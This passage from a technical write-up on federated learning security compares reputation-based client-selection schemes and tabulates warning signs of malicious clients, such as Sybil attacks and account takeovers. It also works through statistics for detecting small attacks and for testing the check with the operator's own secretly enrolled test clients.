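None of these federations has more than 100 clients, so none can represent an attacker share of 0.1%. The four-pronged defence gives the clearest evidence of what selection adds to filters. WAFFLE comes closest to the five arms. *VARS-FL* uses the word "reputation" but assumes that all clients are honest, so its results are not evidence about security.

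### Warning signs in operation

After the scheme goes into use, the operator no longer knows which clients are malicious and has to rely on indirect signs. Most of them have both a harmless and a harmful explanation:

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | Possible harmful cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals jump overnight | A new app version or an expired certificate | Many fake registrations | Whether the refused clients share a software version |
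| The filter starts flagging trusted clients | Seasonal change in their data | Takeovers | Fresh attestation reports |
| Many scores lie just above the threshold | Newcomers with the same starting score | Attackers who know the threshold | How long these clients have been registered |
| New clients send nearly identical updates | Very similar data | A Sybil attack | Whether they are separate devices |
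| The same clients fill most places | They are the ones most often online | Attackers with carefully built records | How often eligible newcomers get a place |
| Accuracy falls for one group only | New conditions in that group | A targeted attack, or unfair exclusion | Refusal rates for that group |

The total number of refusals won't reveal a small attack. If a check wrongly refuses 5% of honest clients, 10,000 honest clients produce about 500 refusals, give or take about 40 from random variation. Ten attackers would add only nine or ten.

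The operator can measure the check more directly by secretly enrolling its own test clients, some working normally and some with known faults, and keeping their updates out of the shared model. If the check catches all 20 faulty test clients, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of clients with the same faults.
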